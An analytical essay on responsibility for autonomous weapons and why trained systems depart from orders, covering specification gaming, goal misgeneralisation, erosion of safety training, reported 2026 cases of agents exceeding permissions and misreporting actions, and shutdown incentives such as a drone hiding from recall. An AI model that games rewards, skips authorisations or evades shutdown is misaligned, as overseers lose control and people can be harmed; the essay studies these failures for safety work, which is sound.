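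The medical comparison gives some reason for doubt. Devitt reports considerable evidence that patients' directives don't improve the outcomes that matter, because illness rarely follows the course anyone planned for. War is at least as unpredictable. She replies that engineers can limit what a machine does, whereas nobody can limit what may happen to a patient, and that an autonomous system won't be able to depart from its authorised actions. But the second point assumes that the weapon will obey, and the directive's users most need to know whether it will. Elsewhere Devitt says it is an open question whether such systems can be predictable enough.

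Even so, directives would help sort cases. If the directive for Sparrow's aircraft did not mention surrender, the people who prepared and signed it were careless. If it allowed the aircraft to bomb people who surrender, they were criminals. If it forbade such attacks, and they had good evidence that the aircraft would comply, the directive is evidence of their innocence. A directive can thus clarify blame when people have planned badly, but when they have planned well and the weapon disobeys, it confirms a gap in responsibility.

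### Blaming the machine

Hellström treats responsibility as something people assign to one another, and asks when they will assign it to robots. He predicts they will do so more readily as robots gain "autonomous power", his term for how much a robot can do, sense and decide on its own. A landmine has very little because it can only explode. Some evidence supports this prediction. In a 1995 study he cites, 21% of participants held a computer morally responsible for errors such as giving patients too much radiation. In a 2006 experiment, people blamed a delivery robot more when it decided for itself whether to continue than when it asked for confirmation.

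Hellström expects the ability to learn to be decisive only for people's inclination to blame robots, which he stresses may not be justified. He shares other researchers' worry that people will blame robots to escape responsibility themselves. The experiments make this worry more serious, because if people will blame a delivery robot, an army whose weapon has bombed the wrong village could shift the blame onto the weapon. Hellström suggests that designers use such findings to discourage misplaced blame, for example by making robots explain their behaviour, which seems to make people blame them less.

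Yet he also thinks it might make sense to "punish" a robot that changes its behaviour in response to praise and blame. Cogley develops this idea into an answer to Sparrow. He argues that a robot must learn from people's criticism to work well among them. For this it will need what he calls "machine guilt", an internal state that represents what it did wrong and how serious that was, and causes it to change its behaviour. It need not feel pain. Cogley thinks such a robot could deserve blame within the limited area in which it works, because blame would mark the act as wrong and lead the robot to acknowledge this, as it does among people.

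He concedes that punishment in the strict sense has to harm someone. But people could still disable or destroy a robot in a way that expressed condemnation, which he calls "punishment*". In his view, punishment hurts people partly because they need the pain of guilt to improve, and it would be better if a robot could improve without pain. He also thinks people should distrust the wish to see a wrongdoer suffer for its own sake.

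This is a good reply to the claim that punishment must involve suffering, but Cogley sets the standard for deserving blame too low. When a user moves a message out of the junk folder, a spam filter represents its mistake and adjusts its parameters to avoid repeating it. It can also treat some mistakes as more serious than others. This is close to what he describes as machine guilt, and nobody thinks a spam filter deserves condemnation. He could say that military robots would make moral distinctions, such as between soldiers and civilians. But a network can learn to sort pictures of soldiers from pictures of civilians in the same way it learns to sort tanks from lorries, without any grasp of why the difference matters.

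A frozen weapon can't learn from blame, so a weapon that could deserve it in Cogley's sense would have to keep learning after deployment, or at least between missions. That would also make it harder to predict, which is awkward for an army that needs it to obey. Engineers could instead retrain the whole fleet, which would be sensible maintenance, but it is hard to see what condemning the weapons would add. The victims' relatives would probably want to hear from the people who had sent the weapons.

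### What Sparrow kept in 2016

In his 2016 article, Sparrow still holds that the most sophisticated weapons raise questions about responsibility, but he calls his earlier argument controversial and no longer bases his case for a ban on it. Instead, he follows the philosopher Thomas Nagel in arguing that respect obliges people, even in war, to treat those they attack as fellow human beings. This requires a relationship between the attacker and the person attacked. If a robot decides whom to kill, he argues, nobody has that relationship with the victim.

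Sparrow sees a weakness in this. If the robot is only a tool, the relationship could be between the victim and the officer who launched it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a building a thousand kilometres away doesn't know exactly who is inside either. Sparrow therefore makes a weaker claim, that killing people with robots expresses contempt for them because most people now see it that way. He cites a 2013 survey by Charli Carpenter that found strong public hostility to such weapons. He compares the wrong to mutilating a corpse, which shows disrespect even though the dead person can't suffer.

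Simpson and Müller had already pointed out that opinion may change. People once found new weapons such as artillery shocking and then got used to them. Sparrow admits in a note that this could happen with robots, though he suspects that outrage will grow instead. The argument from respect has little to do with obedience. It would still apply to a weapon that followed every order, and it would lose its force if the public stopped minding, however often the weapons disobeyed.

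In the article's more relevant discussion of reliability, Sparrow accepts that robots might distinguish military from civilian targets well in limited settings, such as fights between aircraft or submarines, and perhaps better than people. Recognising surrender remains difficult even in those settings. A badly wounded, unconscious soldier can look much like one lying in ambush, and a ship that has lost its guns may look the same on radar as one that can still fight. Soldiers could carry beacons that signal surrender, but an unconscious soldier can't switch one on. The aircraft Sparrow imagined in 2007 recognised a surrender and bombed the soldiers anyway, whereas the weapons he discusses in 2016 might fail to notice one. The second failure seems much more likely and is closer to the kind that engineers can measure.

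Sparrow also denies that doing better than human troops is good enough. If soldiers deliberately or negligently kill two civilians for every ten combatants, it is no defence that others kill three, because they could have killed none. In his view, deploying a machine while knowing that it will sometimes kill civilians is justified only if the number of deaths is all that matters. This overlooks Simpson and Müller's argument, which depends on reducing each civilian's risk rather than the total number of deaths. Sparrow is more convincing about civilians who would prefer robots to soldiers. An invader who offers them that choice is like a robber who lets the victim choose the weapon, so their preference does little to justify the attack.

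### Disobedience with and without a known rate

How wide the gap is depends largely on what people knew about the weapon before they launched it. Suppose good evidence shows that a weapon attacks something its orders forbid on one mission in 10,000. A commander who plans 200 missions can work out that the chance of at least one such attack is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

and can compare this with the record of human troops and the importance of the operation. The people who approve the plan can accept the risk openly, promise to compensate victims and agree on when to withdraw the weapon. If it then makes a forbidden attack, there may be nobody to blame, but relatives can learn who took the risk and for what reason. Sparrow's condition, which allows for accidents, seems to be more or less met.

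If the rate is known only to lie between one in a million and one in a hundred, the chance of a forbidden attack over the same 200 missions is between 0.02% and 87%. No commander can decide whether to accept a risk known so imprecisely. Simpson and Müller's first condition cannot be applied either, because nobody can tell whether r₂ is less than r₁.

A commander who launches a weapon knowing that nobody understands it is reckless and deserves blame, so in that case there is no responsibility gap. An army that knows this could also avoid the gap by not using the weapon. Hellström suggests instead that society share responsibility for unpredictable robots as a calculated risk, as it does with road traffic. But governments can calculate the risk of traffic because they have counted road deaths for decades, and they have no comparable record for these weapons. Most people on the road also benefit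 from traffic, whereas enemy soldiers and civilians have no say in which weapons the other side accepts.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when everybody has good reason to believe they know how often the weapon will depart from its orders, and they are wrong. The weapon passed its tests and the commander signed a careful directive, but the weapon then changed through learning in service or met conditions that the tests did not cover. Nobody was reckless, but the risk they accepted was smaller than the one the weapon posed. Responsibility then moves back to whoever decided that the old test results still applied. If that decision was also reasonable, the gap in responsibility remains. Learning during a mission makes this outcome more likely.

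## How a trained system can come to act against its instructions

Trained systems can depart from their instructions for several ordinary reasons. The designers may have set rewards that a system can increase by disobeying. Training may have produced a system that pursues something that only happened to coincide with what they wanted. Or a system may learn a limit correctly and then lose it while learning something else. None of these explanations requires a theory of free will, which Sparrow thought was needed to explain in what sense an autonomous weapon "could" attack the wrong target. Most of the published evidence comes from video games, mazes and language models, so it is unclear how much of it applies to weapons.

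### Rewards that make disobedience pay

*Specification gaming* is scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. Suppose engineers use reinforcement learning to train a drone to destroy enemy radars. In the simulator it earns 10 points for each radar it destroys and loses 5 if it ignores an order to hold fire. One mission has two radars, and a hold order arrives just after the drone has destroyed the first. The drone finishes with 10 points if it obeys and 15 (20 − 5) if it destroys the second radar anyway. Over many such missions, the drone learns to ignore the order.

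The system has not malfunctioned. Any penalty that is only subtracted from the total can be outweighed by a larger reward, and a radar worth 10 points still gains the system 5 after the 5-point penalty.

If the designers raise the penalty to 15, disobeying earns 20 − 15 = 5 while obeying still earns 10, so the drone learns to hold its fire. But this works because only one radar was left. If n radars are left when the order arrives and the penalty is P, ignoring the order and destroying them all changes the total by 10n − P.

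| Radars left when the order arrives | Gain from disobeying if P = 5 | If P = 15 | If P = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −5 | −40 |
| 2 | +15 | +5 | −30 |
| 6 | +55 | +45 | +10 |

With a penalty of 15, the drone learns to obey when one radar is left and to disobey when there are two or more. A commander might consider this drone more dangerous than one that never obeyed, because it would obey perfectly in a test with only one radar left.

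The designers could instead deduct 15 points for each radar the drone destroys after the order. Each such attack would then lower the drone's score by 5 points, however many radars remained. But the simulator has to detect the violations. If it missed 40% of them, the average penalty would fall to 9 points, and attacking would again raise the drone's expected score.

An enormous penalty has a different drawback, which is that a little radio static would be enough to stop the drone from firing. Suppose the drone receives a noisy signal that has probability p of being a hold order. If the penalty is P, the expected gain from firing is 10 − pP, so when P is 10,000 the drone should fire only if p is below 0.001. That much caution may be right for a raid on radars, which can usually wait, but it would make a gun that protects a ship from missiles useless. Engineers can also take the prohibition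 out of the reward and enforce it in a separate component.

Colijn and Podar give a hypothetical example of a badly chosen reward, in which a weapon's task is to reduce the enemy's presence, as measured by the sound of gunfire. It attacks construction sites and firework displays because they are loud. Someone would very likely notice this fault during simulation. Specification gaming can at least show up during training, and testers who watch what the system does have a fair chance of catching it, though testers who look only at its score will think it is doing well.

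The problem can also arise after training, if a system keeps a record of what has succeeded. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave language models a memory of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, including the feedback each action had received. When presented with a new case, leading models chose the kind of action that had received good feedback before more than 60% of the time, although it harmed the user or the business. One medical assistant told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. The researchers wrote these memories by hand for their 40 main test cases, so the figure doesn't show how often real experience would mislead an agent. But an agent whose notes recorded that officers always praised quick strikes would have a similar memory.

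### Learning the wrong goal

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its rewards are specified perfectly. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this from specification gaming, in which the system earns a high reward. A system that has learned the wrong goal earns a low reward once that goal and the intended one require different actions.

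Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, and it was worth 10. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, and it learned to play well. They then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

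The designers rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, which was exactly what they wanted it to do. The training levels varied enormously, but in every one of them a reward for reaching the right-hand end would have had the same value, so the training program had no way to favour the coin as the goal. Going right was apparently easier to learn.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 new levels, and the trained agent got the coin 59.13% of the time. A crude program that only moved and jumped rightwards at random got it 55.50% of the time, because many coins happened to lie on the way. The small difference could easily be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters rather than to any attempt to get the coin. In one level, the trained agent ended up jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind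 it.

A weapon could appear obedient by the same kind of accident. Suppose that in a drone's simulator, hold orders arrive only when a civilian vehicle drives into view. The policy may learn to hold fire when it detects a civilian vehicle and to ignore the order. It would pass every test in that simulator, but if a commander ordered it to hold fire for a ceasefire when no civilian vehicle was in view, it would attack. In the notation a = f(x, o; θ), the action a would depend on the sensor readings x and not on the order o.

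A system can also attack the wrong thing because it misidentifies it. Colijn and Podar describe a surveillance drone that should follow enemy movements but starts to track aid convoys. That might be goal misgeneralisation, or the drone might have the right goal but mistake the aid lorries for military ones. The difference matters to engineers, because better recognition of lorries would fix only the second fault.

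### What later work found about wrong goals

The problem in CoinRun was fairly easy to fix. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in a level. The equivalent for the drone would be to give hold orders at arbitrary moments in training, with and without civilians nearby.

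Armstrong and colleagues tried to fix the agent without giving it any rewards in the new levels. Their method used observations from those levels to form two hypotheses about what the reward had been for, and a person then chose between them. The resulting agent got the coin 71.70% of the time, compared with 65.42% when it pursued both hypotheses without asking. The company that tested the method also owns it, and tested it on only one game.

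A wrong goal can survive training if it rarely calls for different behaviour from the right one. Suppose each mission is worth between 0 and 1 point, and the two goals call for different behaviour in a share α of the training missions. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 point on each of those missions, so its average is at most α below the best possible. If training can stop at any policy whose average is within ε of the best, it may stop at this one when α is no greater than ε. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a careful version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. For example, if a hold order made a difference in only one simulated mission in a thousand, a drone that ignored every hold order would lose at most 0.001 points per mission on average, which the designers might never notice.

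In one set of experiments, a simulated mouse looked for cheese in a maze, or for keys to open chests. In two of the three environments, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, about 1% was enough. So although 2% of levels was enough in CoinRun, it can't safely be assumed to be enough elsewhere.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a method in which a second program keeps choosing the levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible score. If a policy ignores the cheese, the second program gives it more levels where ignoring the cheese lowers its score. This usually helped a good deal, and in one maze it worked even when only 1% of the starting levels were distinguishing levels. But in the task with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best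 possible score poorly. The method also requires the reward to be correct in the rare situations, and somebody has to include those situations or give the program a way to create them.

Retraining a system for a new purpose doesn't necessarily replace its old goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes, 96 of them on one target and then another. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, a hundred times per pair. Features of the first target, such as its shape, still attracted the agents after the second round of training, even when the second target did not share them. A weapon that behaved the same way might keep some tendency to attack radars after engineers had retrained it to attack launchers instead. These are toy mazes, though, and an army would presumably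 train its weapons for longer. More hopefully, the agents' choices were consistent enough that a simple scoring of the objects predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of pairs not used to set the scores.

Engineers might not be able to find a wrong goal by looking inside the system. The CoinRun agent had a second network that estimated how promising each situation was. Its estimates were highest near the end wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. An engineer might have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, but when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

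### How further learning wears limits away

A system can also learn a limit correctly and then lose it. The limit is stored in the same parameters as everything else, and later training changes those parameters for other purposes. Let H(θ) measure how strongly a hold order suppresses firing, and let L(θ) be the error on a new task, such as recognising a new uniform. One small training step changes H by approximately

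−η ∇H · ∇L

where η is the size of the step, and ∇H and ∇L list how fast H and L change as each parameter increases. H stays the same only if the product happens to be zero. It might rise by luck, but L doesn't mention hold orders, so if H falls the training program has no reason to correct it.

The best evidence that this happens comes from language models. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, and customers often fine-tune them, meaning they train them further for a particular job. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), fine-tuning on even harmless examples from standard datasets can weaken the refusals. The paper lists several proposed explanations, including that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply, or that it affects only a small part of the network. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites earlier work in which 100 harmless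 examples were sometimes enough to cause the full damage.

In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training two models on school mathematics problems, which are far removed from anything dangerous, substantially weakened their refusals, though less than training on harmful examples did. A modified training method, designed to protect the part of the network's internal structure that produces refusals, preserved much more of the models' safety and still taught the mathematics reasonably well. Engineers can therefore avoid some of the erosion, provided they know which limit they want to protect.

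*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found a larger effect in three models that take spoken input. Their rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from single digits to as high as 87.12%. Ordinary training would probably do less damage, because that figure is the worst result and the researchers had chosen harmless recordings that were similar to other material, presumably harmful requests. The models could still detect harmful requests and had only stopped refusing them, which is a more useful finding for weapons. A weapon might similarly still recognise hospitals after it had stopped holding its fire near them, and a test of recognition alone would not reveal the change.

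Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can worsen its behavior in unrelated areas. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained language models to write computer code with security flaws, and the models then gave toxic answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the same sort of flawed code came with an educational purpose. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the flawed-code training on four families of models, two from OpenAI and two from the Chinese Qwen series. It put eight open-ended questions to each model 30 times and had another model grade the answers. The grades fell in all four families. Eight questions and an automatic grader are a rather limited measure of a model's character, but the result has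 at least been repeated in different models.

In all these cases people chose the training material. A weapon that learned in service would determine much of its own through its actions, so a closer parallel is the *self-evolving agent*, a language-model agent that improves itself through its own experience. Shao and colleagues let two models set and solve their own programming problems for 200 steps. The models' safety, measured every ten steps, declined fairly steadily. In another experiment they left the model's parameters unchanged and let a programming agent save lessons from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had these lessons and 54.4% with them in its context. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Freezing θ did not prevent this, because the change was in the memory m.

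*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of agents that evolved with agents that did not. The researchers built a personal assistant with 89 files of emails, calendars, medical records and other data about a fictional user, and gave it everyday tasks with feedback. It could evolve by revising its operating instructions, its memory procedures or its tools. They then stopped the revisions and tested it on new tasks that it could complete safely. Across three models, the evolved agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while paired agents that had not evolved failed none.

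The contrast between 316 and none makes the unevolved agents look much better than they were, because the researchers searched for tests that the evolved agent would fail and the other would pass, rewriting each task up to five times. Across all the versions they tried, evolved agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32%) and unevolved ones 833 times (24%). This comparison is fairer, although the versions still came from a search for failures, and it suggests that evolution made an existing problem about a third worse. The evolved agents also completed more of the final 720 tasks, 47.2% against 35.7%, so anyone who judged the agents by their usefulness would have preferred the evolved ones.

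Many of the experiments on erosion measure refusals, and a model that stops refusing has in one sense become more obedient, though it has lost a standing constraint. A weapon with the same fault might shell a hospital when ordered to, although it would previously have refused. But some of the failures in SEABench are closer to disobedience. In one type, which Das and colleagues call "guardrail erosion", an agent treats a lesson about urgency or completeness as permission to skip a confirmation or an authorisation. The evolved agents failed 45% of the tests for this. A military agent might similarly learn from a week of urgent requests that it need not wait for an officer to approve a target.

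Monitoring the agent's written reasoning is a partial remedy. A monitor that Das and colleagues built for one of the models stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worst when the harm came from a tool the agent had written, because the agent's reasoning could then look harmless.

### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

Evidence also emerged in 2026 from the most capable general-purpose agents. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because in internal tests it sometimes exceeded its permissions and misreported its actions, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, the earlier GPT-6 Astra carried out an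 unauthorised cyber attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. It also mentions that more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in targeting the software platform Hugging Face. In September a different OpenAI model, still in training, reached an outside service that was meant to be off limits. OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours after a monitoring alert, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

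The British percentages come from scenarios designed to reveal such behaviour, so they are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary work. The institute also switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. But misunderstanding does not fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the model identified an action as out of scope in its reasoning and went ahead anyway, on the grounds that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

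Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up, and that OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was hard to balance this persistence against staying within permitted limits. OpenAI had yet to work out what caused the change. The reward may have been badly balanced, as with the radar drone. If training rewarded finished tasks generously and punished unauthorised steps lightly, one would expect roughly this result. The cause may also have been a wrong goal, erosion of earlier training or some mixture of the three, and outsiders can't tell which.

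Despite these failures, language models have become better at following instructions in general. Around 2020, a model would often respond to a request by continuing the text instead of doing what it asked. Models now carry out long tasks from a short description. That ought to help with goal misgeneralisation, because people can state the goal in words, whereas the CoinRun agent had to infer from rewards that it should fetch the coin. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that an agent given its goal in words found a key, unlocked a door and reached a target every time.

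The same agent was also systematically drawn to objects that looked like goals but served no purpose. The paper conjectures that associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games, competed with the instruction. Langosco and colleagues had seen a much simpler agent go out of its way to collect keys it didn't need. Stating the goal in words seems to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

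The differences between models are another reason not to treat these failures as inevitable. In SEABench, the evolved agents built on Kimi K2.5 failed 61% of the safety tests, and those built on GPT 5.6 Luna failed 30%. OpenAI's decision is mildly encouraging, because the company's tests found the fault before the planned release. But the fault shows that an agent can get better at carrying out its task while getting worse at staying within its authority. For a weapon, staying within its authority matters at least as much, and the decline might not show up in a general score for following instructions.

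### What carries over to weapons

Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation result from how reinforcement learning works, whatever the task, so either could affect any weapon with a policy trained on rewards. But many weapons that use machine learning probably use it to recognise targets, and engineers usually train such systems on labelled pictures. That kind of training doesn't involve rewards that a system could earn by disobeying. The nearest equivalent is a classifier's reliance on a misleading clue, which distribution shift then exposes.

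A weapon's limits can weaken after its last test only if the weapon is still changing. Shao and colleagues' result suggests that a growing memory is enough to weaken them, even if the parameters are frozen.

The findings about language models apply less well to a small network that steers a munition. Emergent misalignment probably depends on a model having learned from text how all sorts of people talk and behave, and a steering network has not learned this. A general-purpose agent can also exceed its authority in many ways because it can write programs and use other people's services. A loitering munition can only fly, wait or attack, so it can go wrong in far fewer ways, though these include killing people.

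There is little direct evidence about physical machines. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks from robots and similar systems, warns that self-evolving machines may lose their safety training, but it relies on work by Shao and colleagues, who tested software agents. The evidence applies most directly to language-model agents that help plan attacks and choose targets, because they would be much the same kind of system as the agents in these experiments, with more dangerous tools. The Pentagon appears to foresee such agents in its January 2026 memo.

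The percentages are not forecasts for weapons, because the researchers were mostly looking for failures and often found them by creating awkward situations. But war will create awkward situations too, and an enemy who discovered that a drone held its fire when it saw civilian vehicles, but not when ordered to, would exploit this. Mistakes in war are also harder to undo. OpenAI could stop a training run after two and a half hours, but many drones would have finished their attack by then.

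Orders to hold fire are especially vulnerable to these problems. They may be rare in training, because simulators mainly teach a weapon to find and hit things, so a policy that ignores them loses little reward. They also tend to arrive when the weapon could still gain by attacking. Engineers can correct for both by giving hold orders often, at arbitrary moments and when several valuable targets remain, and by repeating those tests after every update to the weapon's parameters or memory. In simple cases like CoinRun, a small amount of the right variety in training was enough, but nobody has shown publicly how much a weapon would need.

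## Whether a learning system will accept an order to stop

A drone that ignores a hold order because another radar is worth more points than the penalty doesn't keep the order from arriving, but a more capable system might. If it scores points only while it is running, anything that makes it harder to stop can raise its score, so it doesn't need a survival instinct to resist. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on a robot sent out for a drink: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

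Suppose the rest of a mission is worth V points to a weapon, its commander will stop it with probability g, and the weapon can lower that probability to f at a cost of c points. Leaving things alone is worth (1 − g)V and interfering is worth (1 − f)V − c, so interfering pays when

(g − f)V > c

If V is 30 and the weapon could eliminate a 20% chance of recall, it gains by interfering whenever doing so loses it less than 6 points.

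This matters only if the weapon can do something that affects its chance of being stopped, and training or planning has connected that action with a higher score. Thornley's example of a system that meets neither condition is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. MuZero has no representation of people turning it off and couldn't prevent them, so they alone determine whether it shuts down. Many munitions are probably more like MuZero than like Russell's robot. But a drone that learns by trial and error could learn to avoid recalls without representing them. Training might lead it to fly behind hills, where radio signals don't reach, because those flights end in more completed attacks.

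### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known story about a weapon resisting control comes from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. Silicon UK's *US Air Force Denies Simulated AI Drone ‘Attacked’ Operator* reports that he told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. In his story, a simulated drone had the task of destroying missile sites, and a human operator had the final say on each attack. When the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator because the operator was keeping it from its objective. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes a version in which the trainers then taught the drone that it would lose points for killing the operator, and it destroyed the communication tower instead.

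No such simulation had taken place, so the story is not evidence of how any drone has behaved. Hamilton later said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. Mezha.Media quotes him as saying, "We've never run that experiment". He added that the Air Force would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

The thought experiment depends on an unstated assumption that the drone may fire when nobody answers. If it needed a positive "go" for each attack, it could earn no more points after killing the operator or destroying the tower. Engineers could therefore remove the motive by making silence count as refusal. The story also requires a simulator that includes an operator and a tower the drone could hit, and that stops the orders when it hits them.

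The part about the tower is more convincing. A penalty for one way of escaping control leaves the others open. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had objected to penalties for this reason eight years earlier in *Corrigibility*. They argue that a system that still gains by deceiving its programmers has an incentive to look for methods that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare penalties to fitting a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. It would be better to build a system that has no incentive to interfere, and researchers have tried several ways of doing so.

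### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes making the machine uncertain about its objective. In the paper's model, a robot aims to do whatever is best for a human, but doesn't know exactly how good or bad the action it is considering would be. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

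Suppose the action is an attack, worth +10 with probability 0.7 (the vehicle is a missile launcher) and −20 with probability 0.3 (it is a school bus). Acting at once is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

Deferring to an officer who always judges correctly is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because the officer allows good attacks and stops bad ones. The robot gains 6 by leaving its off switch alone.

If the officer errs with probability e in either case, deferring is worth

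0.7(1 − e) × 10 − 0.3e × 20 = 7 − 13e

which is still better than acting at once while e is below 6/13, or about 46%. An officer who did only slightly better than a coin toss would be worth consulting. But if the robot is certain that the attack is worth +10, acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10(1 − e). It gains nothing by deferring even to a perfect officer, and it loses by deferring to anyone who might make a mistake.

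More generally, suppose the robot's probability that the attack is good is p, and p is high enough that acting is better than switching off. Deferring is then better than acting at once when e is below 2(1 − p)/(2 − p).

| Robot's confidence p | Value of acting at once | Deferring is better if the officer's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 46% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 2% |
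| 0.999 | 9.97 | 0.2% |

A weapon built on this principle would therefore have less reason to accept a stop order as it learned and grew more confident. That would be tolerable if its confidence were justified, since most of the officer's vetoes would then be mistakes. But learning can raise confidence without improving accuracy. A classifier that keeps learning from the same misleading clue can become almost certain that civilian lorries are military vehicles, and the weapon would then give little weight to an officer's correct objection.

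The problem could make itself worse, because e is also the weapon's own estimate. A weapon that mistook lorries for launchers would count an officer's veto of an attack on a lorry as the officer's mistake. With each such veto, its estimate of e would rise while the error rate it would tolerate fell.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise that an overconfident machine is hard to correct, but they warn that a machine less confident than the evidence warrants does its job badly. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and deferring reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. A machine also should not always defer. They give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the passenger a big red off switch. There would be a similar reason for a gun that defends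 a ship to ignore a stop message that probably came from the enemy.

The worked example simplifies the published model by using a fixed error rate. In the published model, the human lets an action worth U proceed with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means worse judgement. Mistakes are therefore rarer when more is at stake. If β is 5, the officer wrongly stops 12% of the good attacks but allows only 2% of the bad ones, and deferring is worth about 6.1. It is doubtful that officers under fire are also most accurate when the stakes are highest.

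The off-switch model assumes that the robot can learn about the objective only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that if the robot had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies cases where the human and the robot each know things the other doesn't. Giving either of them more information can make the robot defer more or less, so giving an officer better sensors would not reliably make a weapon easier to stop.

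Soares and colleagues' deeper objection is that a system can be unsure how to achieve its goal but certain that the goal is right. In their example, programmers tell a system to maximise people's internal satisfaction, expecting to be able to correct it by saying they are dissatisfied. The system investigates whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and resists attempts to stop it from drugging them. Similarly, a weapon might be unsure which vehicles were military but certain that destroying military vehicles was good. It would use an officer's help to identify a lorry but would have no reason to stop for a ceasefire. The off-switch game avoids this problem only by assuming that the robot's aim is whatever the human really wants, and nobody knows how to train a weapon to have that aim.

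### Learning from interruptions

A weapon that learns in service may also learn from the occasions when people stop it. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. If each trip counts as a single choice, the average reward for going outside is 0.5, which is less than the reward for sorting. The owners shut the robot down only to keep it dry, but it learns to stay indoors.

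A weapon might similarly learn to avoid being recalled. Suppose a drone gets a reward of 10 for attacking its target by the direct route, but its commander recalls it on half of those flights, and then it gets nothing. A longer route behind hills yields only 8 because it uses more fuel, but no recall can reach the drone there. If its learning algorithm treats recalls as part of the task, the direct route averages 5 and the hidden one 8, so the drone learns to fly out of radio contact.

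Orseau and Armstrong call a system *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't distort what it eventually learns, which means it should come to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. A safely interruptible drone would value the direct route at the full 10 and have no reason to hide. Their method treats an interruption as a temporary change in the system's own behaviour, so a recalled drone flies home as if it had chosen to. The drone's learning algorithm has to handle this change correctly.

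*Q-learning*, a standard form of reinforcement learning, does. It keeps an estimate Q of how many points each action will eventually bring in each situation. After each step, it moves the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(next situation, any action)

where r is the reward just received and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula uses the best next action, whether or not the system takes it. If somebody makes the drone turn back just before the target, its estimate for the approach still rests on the attack it could have made. *Sarsa*, a close relative, uses the next action the system really takes, so the recalls pull its estimate down, and Orseau and Armstrong prove that it isn't safely interruptible. They repair it by having it use an action drawn from its own uninterrupted policy instead.

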